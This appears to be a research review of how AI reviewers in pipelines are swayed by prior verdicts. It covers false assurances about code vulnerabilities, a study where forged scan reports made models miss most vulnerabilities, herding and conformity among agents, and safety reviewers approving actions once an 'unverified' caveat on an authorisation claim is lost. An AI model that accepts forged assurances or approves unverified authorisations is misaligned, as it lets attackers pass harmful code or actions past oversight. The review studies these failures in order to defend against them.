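The models' explanations are stronger evidence that they were not simply looking more closely. In one authorship test, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions when told that a senior security engineer had written them, but otherwise called them safe. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine and was partly right about two more.

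### Judges who rarely repeat a planted error

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found very different results in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, which studied senior agents, models that turn other agents' work into a final decision. In one task, a model acted as the judge in 120 US Supreme Court cases. It could open files containing each case's facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' arguments. The researchers inserted a false procedural fact, usually about the lower court's decision, into one side's excerpts and left the case record correct.

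Across eight models, the judges stated the false fact as true in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. Another model classified the rulings, and three people checked a sample of 100. The rate would be about 1% by their majority vote, but 13% by one person's labels.

However, the judges seldom pointed out the error. With a basic prompt, 86% of rulings gave the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong, and 9% named the error and rejected it. When the prompt also listed a judge's duties, such as evaluating arguments against the record, the share naming the error rose to 25%. Claude Opus 5 went from 53% to 84%, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B stayed at about zero. Listing the duties made no clear difference to how often the judges repeated the error. A ruling that silently corrects an error is sound, but it doesn't warn people who later rely on the lawyer's argument.

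The low rate doesn't prove that the judges checked the record. Supreme Court cases are public, and the models may have remembered them from training, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions also told the judges to begin by stating what the lower court had held, which directed their attention to the detail the researchers had usually changed.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap exists because the studies counted different things. Xie and colleagues counted only rulings that stated the false fact as true, while Kapetanovic and colleagues also measured shifts of a fraction of a point. The closest match to the 2.9% is the 10.2% of correct judgments that a wrong label overturned in the industry test. The gap between these two figures is much smaller than the other figures suggest.

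The source of the error probably mattered too. A judge has good reason to doubt lawyers, because they argue for a client, but no similarly obvious reason to doubt an automated security analysis.

The judges in the court cases also had a correct record to consult, and such a reference can help. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), AI judges gave high ratings to answers known to be correct 73.3% of the time when they couldn't see the right answer and 97.5% of the time when they could.

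But access to the source material doesn't stop earlier verdicts from biasing reviewers. The models that reviewed labelled code could read all of it. In another task by Xie and colleagues, models acted as conference chairs and could read the full text of 118 submitted papers. For each paper, three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review argued for it. With the basic prompt, the chairs sided with the vague majority against the real decision 48% of the time. They disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time when they saw only the paper, so the reviews seem to have added about 17 percentage points. Removing the reviewers' scores barely changed the result, so numerical anchoring can't be the main cause.

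These chairs may have been right to side with the majority. In a small check on four papers, two human readers mostly thought the majority had the better-supported case.

Telling the chairs their duties lowered the 48% to 28%, slightly below the rate at which they disagreed with the real decision when they saw only the paper. But it also made them resist good reviews, lowering their agreement with the real decision from 99% to 91% when the majority wrote detailed reviews supporting it. Such a prompt may therefore make an AI reviewer less willing to agree with other reviewers without making it better at judging which reviews deserve weight.

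More of the results fit the explanation that earlier verdicts sway reviewers more when errors are harder to check. A judge can look up what a lower court decided, but a paper's reviewer can't look up whether it deserves acceptance. Shahriar and colleagues found a similar difference within code. Explicit labels shifted detection by 19.7 points for flaws that require following a program's logic, such as division by zero, and by 12.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. Temkit's results also fit, since the models shifted most on items they were unsure about.

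This may also explain why code review was the least affected category in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study but the most affected in Temkit's. Temkit asked whether code was "production-ready", and five human raters agreed much less about how clear-cut the code items were than about the comments or meals. If ease of checking explains the difference, reviewers should find it easier to resist a note about a specific line of code than a verdict on the whole program, because the note gives them something definite to check.

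### Model strength

The studies also used different generations of models.

| Study | Models tested as reviewers |
|---|---|
| Tapwal and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Zephyr-7B |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, and five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters |
| Temkit | GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters |
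| Shahriar and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five open models |
| Xie and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and GLM-5.3 with its smaller Flash version |

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. Tapwal and colleagues used small models that were already old when their study appeared, and most of the models Kapetanovic and colleagues used were at least a generation behind. Xie and colleagues tested the newest models of the group, so the low error rate in their court cases might seem to reflect progress.

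More capable models were not consistently harder to sway. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored only 19 on a general index of model ability in September 2026, compared with 51 for Claude Opus 5, but it repeated the planted error in only 4% of its rulings. GLM-5.3 had the third-highest score of the eight models and sided with the vague majority of reviewers most often. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 shifted more than any of the small open models.

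In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three AI judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They also found that what they showed a judge affected the results more than which judge they used. They didn't study earlier verdicts, but their result suggests that giving a reviewer the relevant records may help more than replacing it with a stronger model.

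Stronger reviewers may still do better when they have nothing to look up. Claude Opus 5, the highest scorer on the index, was the only chair that sided with the vague majority no more often than its own reading of the papers would predict. But one model is weak evidence, and models can react in opposite ways to the same information. Guerra and colleagues compared six judges' blind ratings of answers with ratings they gave when shown the discussion that preceded each answer. The discussion looked more harmful in some judges' informed ratings than in their blind ones, and less harmful in others'.

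None of these studies gave the same models the same wrong verdicts both with and without a record that could expose the error, so their results can't separate these explanations.

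## How AI reviewers treat false alarms and false assurances

AI models that look for security holes in code tend to check false alarms but accept false assurances. The main evidence is an experiment by Liu and Gao, the closest counterpart to the CAD experiments. They tested eleven configurations, each a model with its built-in reasoning mode on or off. False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it.

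### One function and its notes

The researchers used pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of code from real projects. One function in each pair contains a vulnerability, and the other is the same function after its developers fixed it. A reviewer that understands the code should flag the first and clear the second. The main set had 187 pairs.

One pair, a vulnerable function and its fixed version, comes from gpac, a program for handling video and audio. The function uses a number called pps_id to choose a position in an array. The vulnerable version rejects numbers above 255 but accepts negative ones, which would make the program access memory outside the array. The fixed version rejects negative numbers too.

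Liu and Gao's analysis program produces notes on which conditions always hold at each risky operation and what the function fails to guarantee. They altered these notes to create false ones. The table paraphrases the notes on the array access.

| Version of the function | Type of note | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | True | pps_id is at most 255, but nothing rules out a negative number |
| Vulnerable | False assurance | Line 12 checks that pps_id is not negative (line 12 actually just exits the function) |
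| Fixed | True | pps_id is between 0 and 255 |
| Fixed | False alarm | Nothing rules out a negative number |

The last row shows one of their methods for making false alarms. They copied the concern that the fix had removed onto the fixed version and deleted any note that contradicted it. If the fix had removed no such concern, they falsely stated that a real check did not protect the operation. A model could disprove any of these false notes by reading the function. Each prompt asked the model to reason step by step about the code and end with a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

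Some models also reviewed the functions without notes. Compared with that baseline, showing them every true note raised accuracy by 2 points, and showing only the notes about operations involved in the fix raised it by 4 to 6 points. None of these gains was significant, so a company that passes such notes to its AI reviewer may gain little even when the notes are right.

### The asymmetry measure

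As described earlier, Liu and Gao use true notes about the same operations as their baseline. They calculate a shift for each kind of false note and then take the difference:

assurance shift = share of "safe" verdicts with false assurances − share with true notes

alarm shift = share of "vulnerable" verdicts with false alarms − share with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

They calculated the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on fixed ones. The asymmetry is zero if a model follows false assurances and false alarms equally, as it would if notes only made it more or less willing to flag code. Shahriar and colleagues concluded that the bare "SAFE" and "VULNERABLE" labels in their experiment had roughly that effect.

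### What the false notes did

The first four configurations gave these results. DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Flash are the same model with reasoning off and on.

| Configuration | Vulnerable functions caught: true notes | Vulnerable functions caught: false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes | Fixed functions cleared: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
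| DeepSeek-Flash (reasoning) | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (reasoning) | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen-Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

Three of these changes were significant: DeepSeek-Chat's loss with false assurances, and the gains that DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Flash made with false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss was similar in size to DeepSeek-Chat's but was based on only 29 functions.

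Liu and Gao devised the asymmetry measure after seeing these results, so they tested it on seven new models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. They wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before running the models. They kept this registration private until they had the data, so no one else can confirm its date.

The prediction held. Across the new models, the average assurance shift was 0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so false alarms tended to backfire. The mean asymmetry was 0.16 after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. About a third of the asymmetry came from false alarms backfiring, and the rest came from models following false assurances.

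Detection of vulnerable functions fell significantly in four of the seven models, by 19 points each in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 in Qwen3.7-Flash and 13 in Qwen3.7-Max. Kimi K2.6 was the clear exception, as neither kind of false note affected it. With true notes it called 79% of functions vulnerable and cleared only 22% of the fixed ones, so it may have flagged code too readily for any note to matter much.

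The 19-point losses are probably a poor guide to the typical effect, because they are the largest of several estimates from fewer than 100 functions each. The effect also varied between samples, with Qwen-Plus losing only one point on the main set but 11 on a later one. When Liu and Gao pooled three sets of functions for DeepSeek-Chat and two for Qwen-Plus, each model lost 8 points, and both losses were significant. They hadn't planned this analysis, but it covers far more functions.

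The loss relative to blind review may be even smaller. True notes about the relevant operations had raised DeepSeek-Chat's detection by about 6 points over having no notes, though not significantly. Perhaps half of its 11-point loss on the main set therefore came from losing this help, and only the other half was a drop below blind review.

The experiment also covered only short functions that the models reviewed in isolation, and nine of the eleven configurations ran without reasoning. None of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

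### Why an alarm starts a search

Liu and Gao propose that an alarm prompts a model to search the code, whereas an assurance leads it to stop searching. A model told that a check is missing looks for it, and usually finds it if the function has been fixed. If the model is instead told that line 12 makes the check, it has less reason to look at that line and may turn to other operations.

The models' answers fit this explanation. The researchers counted how often an answer disputed a false note.

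| Configuration | False alarms disputed | False assurances disputed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 80% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Flash (reasoning) | 49% | 14% |
| Qwen-Plus | 36% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (reasoning) | 26% | 7% |

These rates come from a search for certain phrases, which missed at least a quarter of the disputes in a sample of answers. Two AI annotators who labelled that sample estimated that models rejected 70 to 81% of false alarms and 43 to 50% of false assurances, a narrower gap than the search found.

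Qwen-Plus is an exception that supports the explanation. It disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and the assurances barely affected its detection of vulnerabilities in the same functions. When it disputed an assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases. But when it disputed a false alarm, it still called the fixed function vulnerable in 14 of 35 cases, presumably for other reasons.

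False assurances might also be harder to disprove, because a model must establish that no check exists, whereas it can refute a false alarm by finding one. Liu and Gao tested this by asking DeepSeek-Chat only to verify each claim against the code.

| Claim | Refuted by DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| True alarm | 45% |

DeepSeek-Chat could therefore refute most false assurances when told to check them, and the gap in its ordinary reviews seems to come mainly from whether it checked. Difficulty also played some part. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. False assurances from real tools may be harder to refute than these, which cited a line that plainly did not contain the claimed check.

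In the last two rows of the table, DeepSeek-Chat refuted false assurances nearly 40 times as often as true ones, but false alarms less than twice as often as true ones. An assurance it rejects is therefore probably wrong, but its rejection of an alarm is only weak evidence against the alarm.

The prompt may also have made the alarms weaker evidence than the assurances. It described the analysis as exact for the function but not covering the code that calls it. A model that accepted an assurance therefore had good reason to consider the operation safe, while one that accepted an alarm could still suppose that the calling code made the missing check. This could explain why alarms moved verdicts less, but not why models disputed alarms more often.

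Liu and Gao acknowledge that they have not directly demonstrated their mechanism. They suggest that models trained to agree with users may accept a claim more readily when it leaves them less work to do.

### When alarms are true, or hard to refute

Doubting alarms helps only when the alarms are false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested language models on 200 warnings about real Android drivers, 40 of which pointed to confirmed bugs. When the models had the final say on which warnings to dismiss, every model dismissed some of those 40. The researchers then had the models gather the relevant code and set up a precise analysis for a conventional program to run. That system removed 49 to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 warnings that pointed to bugs.

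Models that write code can follow false alarms much more readily than Liu and Gao's reviewers did. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran an analysis program after each line a model wrote and showed the model any alarm. In one set of tasks, the server had to accept connections from outside its own machine, and the program flagged the setting that allowed this. The three models were told to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which left the server unreachable.

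These results probably differ from Liu and Gao's for two reasons. A model that looks for a supposedly missing check can find it in the code, but here the flagged setting really was present, and only the task description showed that it was needed. The system also deleted the flagged line and everything after it whenever an alarm appeared, up to five times per program. A model that kept the setting therefore faced the same alarm again, so some of the apparent obedience may come from repetition. The models didn't always remove what was flagged. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept another kind of flagged behaviour, requests to web addresses chosen while the program runs, in 53% of cases.

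### What reduced the harm from false assurances

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how each changed DeepSeek-Chat's detection of vulnerable functions when the assurances were false.

| Change to the review | Functions used | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | Main set | +18 points |
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | New set | +8 points |
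| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11 points |
| Print the code of each line that a note cites | Main set | No effect |
| Remove all assurances, true and false | Main set | No effect |
| Get a first verdict before showing the notes | Development set | +5 points |
| Check claims in a separate call and remove those refuted | Development set | +6 points |
| Check claims in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | Development set | +13 points |
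| Check claims in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | Final test set | +12 points |
| Combine a first verdict with the separate check | Development set | +6 points |

Rewording the assurances produced a highly significant gain on 83 functions, but on new functions the gain was less than half as large and no longer significant. Liu and Gao had used the same 83 functions to pick this change as the best of four, which favours lucky results. They then developed further changes on one set of functions and kept another for a single final test.

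Printing the cited code did not help. In the gpac example, the model would have seen the supposed check on line 12 next to an instruction that only exits the function. Seeing the contradiction was apparently not enough when nothing prompted the model to compare the two. Removing assurances altogether was harmful, because it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

The model first gave a verdict, then saw the notes and was instructed to keep that verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code justified a different one. This did little against false assurances, but it was the only change that made true notes significantly more useful, raising accuracy with all the true notes by 5 points on the development set. Liu and Gao did not include it in the final test.

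The separate check performed best. It uses two calls. The first checks each claim and quotes the code that decides it. The second reviews the function with the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. In the final test, on 300 new pairs, the separate check raised DeepSeek-Chat's detection rate when given false assurances from 54% to 66% (the confidence interval for the gain was 5 to 19 points). Accuracy with true notes did not change.

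The gain was larger than the harm it was meant to undo, since false assurances had lowered DeepSeek-Chat's detection on those functions by only about 6 points compared with true notes. Besides removing a bad influence, the list of contradicted claims probably pointed the model to the vulnerable operation, because learning that a supposed check doesn't exist amounts to a true alarm there. This would also explain why showing the contradicted claims worked better than removing them.

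With the same procedure, Qwen-Plus's detection rose from 78% to 84% and its detection with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was significant. With only two models tested and inconclusive results for one of them, a company would need to try the procedure on its own reviewer before relying on it. The procedure also requires an extra call for every function.

Instructions are a weak defence against deliberate deception too. Shahriar and colleagues forged reassuring details about a code change, including a fake report from an earlier scan. In a simulated review pipeline, the forgeries made models miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected, and defensive prompts did not solve the problem. Reviewers' weaker scrutiny of assurances is especially unfortunate because an attacker who wants vulnerable code to pass would forge them.

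### How this compares with radiology

Radiologists and these models respond similarly to false alarms. Experienced radiologists dismiss most false prompts, and the NHS readers described earlier cleared more healthy women when the AI had falsely marked their mammograms. DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Flash cleared more fixed functions with false alarms than with true notes. The causes may differ, since a model can find the check that was falsely reported missing, while a radiologist still has to judge what a marked shadow is.

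The comparison is looser for false assurances. A missing CAD mark is an implicit assurance, and readers missed 2 to 25 points more of the cancers the software had failed to mark. Liu and Gao's assurances were explicit, and each named a particular check. Explicit assurances may be more persuasive, as they seem to have been for the students who read "Cancer Absent" beside a mammogram. The loss of about 8 points could therefore overstate how much a model would miss because of a missing mark.

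An explicit assurance also gives the reviewer a claim to test. The separate checking call worked by comparing each claim with the code. When a mark is missing, there is no claim to compare, so the same remedy can't help unless the earlier reviewer also lists what it checked and found safe.

### What AI reviewers miss outside the marked places

There is little direct evidence on how AI reviewers handle unmarked findings. The British CAD trial compared how often readers found unmarked cancers with and without the software. The nearest equivalent for AI reviewers is a condition in which Liu and Gao showed models only true alarms about operations away from the fix, leaving the important operation unmarked. Accuracy was the same as with no notes for DeepSeek-Chat and one point higher for DeepSeek-Flash.

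That result is mildly reassuring, but it combines vulnerable and fixed functions. If the notes made a model miss more vulnerabilities but wrongly flag fewer fixed functions, the two effects could have cancelled out, as gains and losses did in the British trial. Separate figures for the vulnerable functions would add the most to this evidence.

A pilot by the same researchers is more worrying. DeepSeek-Chat reviewed 30 pairs and judged both functions correctly in 10 of them without notes and in 11 with notes. When the notes were a checklist of concerns to resolve, it judged only five or six pairs correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. It may have treated the review as done once it finished the list, like a radiologist who stops searching after dealing with the prompts. But the sample is small, and the researchers don't report whether the vulnerabilities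 it missed were on the list.

A model that reviews the same work again may not look for errors in new places. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier test in which a second review by the same model produced 62% more false positives without finding a larger share of the real errors, though Song no longer relies on that test's conclusions.

The evidence on people reviewing code is stronger. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs containing planted problems. Some started from a ChatGPT review that listed 42% of the planted problems on average. Their final reviews listed a median of 50%, the same as reviews written from scratch. If they had found the remaining problems at the same rate as developers working from scratch, they would have reached about 70%. Some of the shortfall could be because the problems ChatGPT missed were also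 harder for people to find, but the developers also concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had commented on. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch.

Tests of AI models on marked medical images could come closest to the CAD experiments, but Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, tested only correctly placed marks. They asked a small model whether photographs of the retina showed bleeding or drusen, which are yellow deposits. Outlining the real abnormality raised accuracy from 58% to 75%. Adding a written statement that named the wrong condition lowered it to 46%, even with the correct outline still there. The false statement overrode the correct mark, but the experiment does not show what the model would miss if an abnormality had no outline.

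When models write code, a lack of alarms from an analysis program is a poor measure of the weaknesses that remain. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of giving these alarms to three models. On one set of tasks, all twelve combinations significantly increased the share of programs that worked and had no alarms, but only two significantly increased the share that worked and were secure. Fixing what the analysis program had flagged often left other weaknesses in place or broke the program.

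A narrow instruction can make a model leave out serious problems it would otherwise report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding. Four models almost always reported the life-threatening finding when asked for all significant findings. But when Shin asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. In a later test of newer models with 24 descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 still reported it in at least 83% of cases, while GPT-5 never did in its usable answers.

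Shin's models had been told what to discuss, so they may have detected the second finding but left it out. A flag alone doesn't narrow a reviewer's task in this way. But if the second model in a pipeline is told only to check whether a particular flag is correct, its task is similarly narrow, and its answers may be too.

Shin also tested a second reviewer that saw the first one's work. GPT-4o-mini assessed the nodule in 24 descriptions but never mentioned the dangerous finding each also contained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each description and report, with instructions to look for critical findings the report had omitted. It caught all 24, and raised a false alert on three of 24 other descriptions that contained no such finding. An AI reviewer can therefore still catch a finding that an earlier report omitted, at least when its instructions are to look for omissions and the description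 states the finding outright.

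## What happens to marks as they pass through several stages

Most experiments so far have shown one reviewer a single mark or set of marks. Longer chains add two problems. Reviewers who see all the earlier verdicts may stop adding evidence of their own, so that a long run of agreement rests on the first few opinions. Each stage can also shorten or reword a mark before passing it on, so "someone says this is authorised, but nobody has checked" may become "this is authorised".

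### How an information cascade forms

An information cascade begins when a reviewer's best choice is to follow the earlier verdicts regardless of its own evidence. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) introduced the idea. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the example of patients who refuse good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

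Suppose reviewers judge in turn whether an action is harmful. Each has its own evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and sees every earlier verdict but not the evidence behind it. When the earlier verdicts and a reviewer's own evidence balance exactly, the reviewer follows its own evidence.

The first reviewer has only its own evidence. The second reviewer's evidence either agrees with the first verdict or creates a tie, so its verdict also reflects its own evidence. If both return "sound", a third reviewer with evidence of harm has two pieces of evidence against one and should also return "sound". Its verdict then reveals nothing about what it found, so the fourth reviewer is in the same position as the third, as is every later reviewer. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first.

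The chain therefore settles as soon as one verdict leads by two. Two reviewers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and the process restarts, so the chance of settling on the wrong answer is:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

On average, only about three and a half reviewers report their own evidence before this happens. The table compares the last verdict in such a chain with a majority vote among blind reviewers whose errors are independent.

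| Number of reviewers | Last verdict in the chain is wrong | Majority of blind reviewers is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 15.5% | 2.6% |

Even an endless chain is only slightly more accurate than a blind panel of five, but its verdict can look far more certain. When 21 reviewers in a chain all agree, their verdicts contain only two pieces of evidence, and the chance that they are right is about 84%. The odds that they were right would be more than 50 million to one if all 21 had reviewed blind and independently.

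How often the chain settles on the wrong answer depends on the rule for ties. The example uses the rule in *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (2020). In the survey's version, a tied reviewer tosses a coin, so it sometimes repeats the first verdict without any evidence for it. The chain then settles on the wrong answer 24.7% of the time.

### What the result depends on

The example assumes that harmful and sound actions are equally common, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that all reviewers are equally accurate and take this into account. If only one action in 100 were harmful, reviewers this weak would call every action sound from the start, so their verdicts would carry no information.

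The 2.6% figure is the less robust of the two because it holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose the reviewers are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the actions but only 30% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A blind majority of 21 is then wrong about 20% of the time and the chain about 22%, so hiding the verdicts gains little when the same actions are hard for all of the reviewers.

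Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on little evidence. If everyone learns one new fact that points the other way, the lead shrinks to one and the next reviewer's own evidence can affect the verdict again. Even without a new fact, a later reviewer who is right more than about 84% of the time should overrule the cascade when their own evidence contradicts it. If reviewers can see the earlier evidence as well as the verdicts, evidence keeps accumulating and a long enough chain almost always reaches the right answer.

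The order of reviewers matters too. If the first is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, every later reviewer should defer to the first, so the chain is wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept senior judges from swaying the rest. Layered review usually has the safer order, since the cheapest and weakest reviewer goes first. But cascades still form quickly unless each later reviewer has better evidence than all the earlier ones combined.

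Reviewers usually reveal more of their evidence when they can give finer verdicts, such as degrees of confidence, but adding only a middle option can make them reveal less. In one of the survey's examples, a reviewer's penalty grows with the square of its error. With three options and evidence that is 70% accurate, the first reviewer does best to choose the middle one whatever it has seen, and everyone after it does the same, but five options work much better.

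### Cascades among language models

Language models differ somewhat from the rational reviewers in this theory. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models by giving them one piece of evidence and the verdicts of one to three advisers. The evidence and each adviser had the same stated accuracy, so a reviewer following Bayes' rule would give each a weight of 1.

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on each adviser | Followed own evidence when tied |
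|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models relied on others most when all the evidence was weak, and they weighted human and AI advisers about equally. The distortion was small in absolute terms, because a weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. Each accuracy level came with a different subject, which may explain part of the pattern. The behaviour in ties could matter more, because if the reviewers in the worked example followed their own evidence in only 61% of ties, their chain would settle on the wrong answer about 23% of the time.

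The researchers fixed the advisers' verdicts in advance, so no cascade could develop. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let verdicts accumulate. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs and could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. Each AI agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had. The study used 13 models and 168,480 agents, and all the agents in a given population ran on the same model.

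When agents could see the counts, the first 30 agents' choices were a better predictor of a song's later popularity than its appeal to agents who saw no counts. This was true of 12 of the 13 models when the titles appeared in random order and of all 13 when the most recommended songs came first. In the original human data, later choices moved back towards people's independent preferences in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices did not consistently correct in this way.

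Models with higher scores on a general ability index strayed less from their independent choices, and GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did when the list was in order of popularity. This is better evidence that capability helps than the single-reviewer studies gave, although even the less susceptible models didn't reliably correct themselves.

The comparison with people is loose, because people listened to the songs and the agents read lyrics. A recommendation also has no right answer, so the experiment can't show how often a review chain would err. But the counts influenced which songs the agents read, much as flags may influence which items a busy reviewer opens. Herding weakened when the agents could read 12 songs instead of four.

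A group can also stay on a position after the agents who pushed it there have gone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a group of 50, told it everyone's current opinion on a two-sided question and asked for its own. Across nine models, this formula described the probability P that the agent chose the first side:

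P = ½ × (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

Here m is the first side's lead as a share of the group, β is the pull of the majority, and h is the model's own leaning. If β is large and h is small, a group that starts with a strong majority against the model's leaning can keep that majority. This was true of more than 60% of the questions for one model, Gemma 3 27B.

In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. These agents moved the group to the opposite view, and it stayed there after the researchers removed them. On a question about renewable energy, however, the group returned to its original view even after 225 such agents had joined and left. The agents could consult opinions but not evidence, so these results are a poor guide to errors that a reviewer can check.

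### Agreement and repetition

Conformity would do less harm if earlier verdicts corrected errors as readily as they caused them. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested whether they do, using four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw answers from six simulated peers and answered again.

| Peers' answers | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
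|---|---|---|
| Split | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | n/a |
| All correct | n/a | 51.5% |

Peers who were unanimously wrong raised induced errors by 47 percentage points, while peers who were unanimously correct raised corrections by only 19. The researchers note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may have limited the corrections. These figures are averages, and models differed widely. When all six peers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 96% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B gave up 18%. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a prompt to reflect reliably reduced induced errors while preserving corrections.

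Much of this effect requires no peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six small models six lines giving a wrong answer, such as "The answer is B", without saying whose answer it was. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only told them to double-check. Attributing the lines to six numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%.

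Repeating one unattributed line could even be more persuasive than adding different speakers. A pipeline that copies the same flag into a summary, a log and a comment may therefore influence the next reviewer as if several reviewers had raised the flag.

### Caveats lost in handoffs

A mark's content can also change between stages without anyone intending to deceive. For example, one agent passes on a claim that an action is authorised and notes that nobody has verified it. Another agent summarises the message, a memory system stores a shorter version, and the final reviewer reads that the action is authorised but not that the claim is unverified.

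*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured the effect on 11 models acting as safety reviewers. The main test used 40 actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. The table shows how often four of the models approved them.

| Reviewer | No claim of authorisation | Claim labelled "unverified" | Claim without the label | Claim labelled "verified" |
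|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Without the label, reviewers approved these actions about as often as when the note said "verified". The first three models approved fewer actions when the claim was labelled unverified than when there was no claim. They seem to have treated an honest caveat as a reason for suspicion. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost everything once the note mentioned authorisation, even with the caveat.

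Removing the label also removed the words attributing the claim to another agent, so Hu tested attribution separately. With only a note that the requester had reported the authorisation, Llama-3.1-8B approved 19% of the actions and Qwen2.5-14B approved 87%. Attributing a claim to its source therefore can't reliably replace a statement that nobody has checked it.

Ordinary handoffs often lost the caveat. Five models wrote 60 summaries, of which 10 to 13% presented the authorisation as fact, and the smallest model wrote nearly all of those. Memory notes lost the caveat in 36 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B kept it in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes, so a model that summarises faithfully may still store misleading notes.

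Hu then ran a full chain with a summariser, a memory system and a final reviewer, testing three models as the reviewer. The models approved 0 to 5% of the risky actions when the label was intact and 57 to 81% after the chain.

### What the label costs

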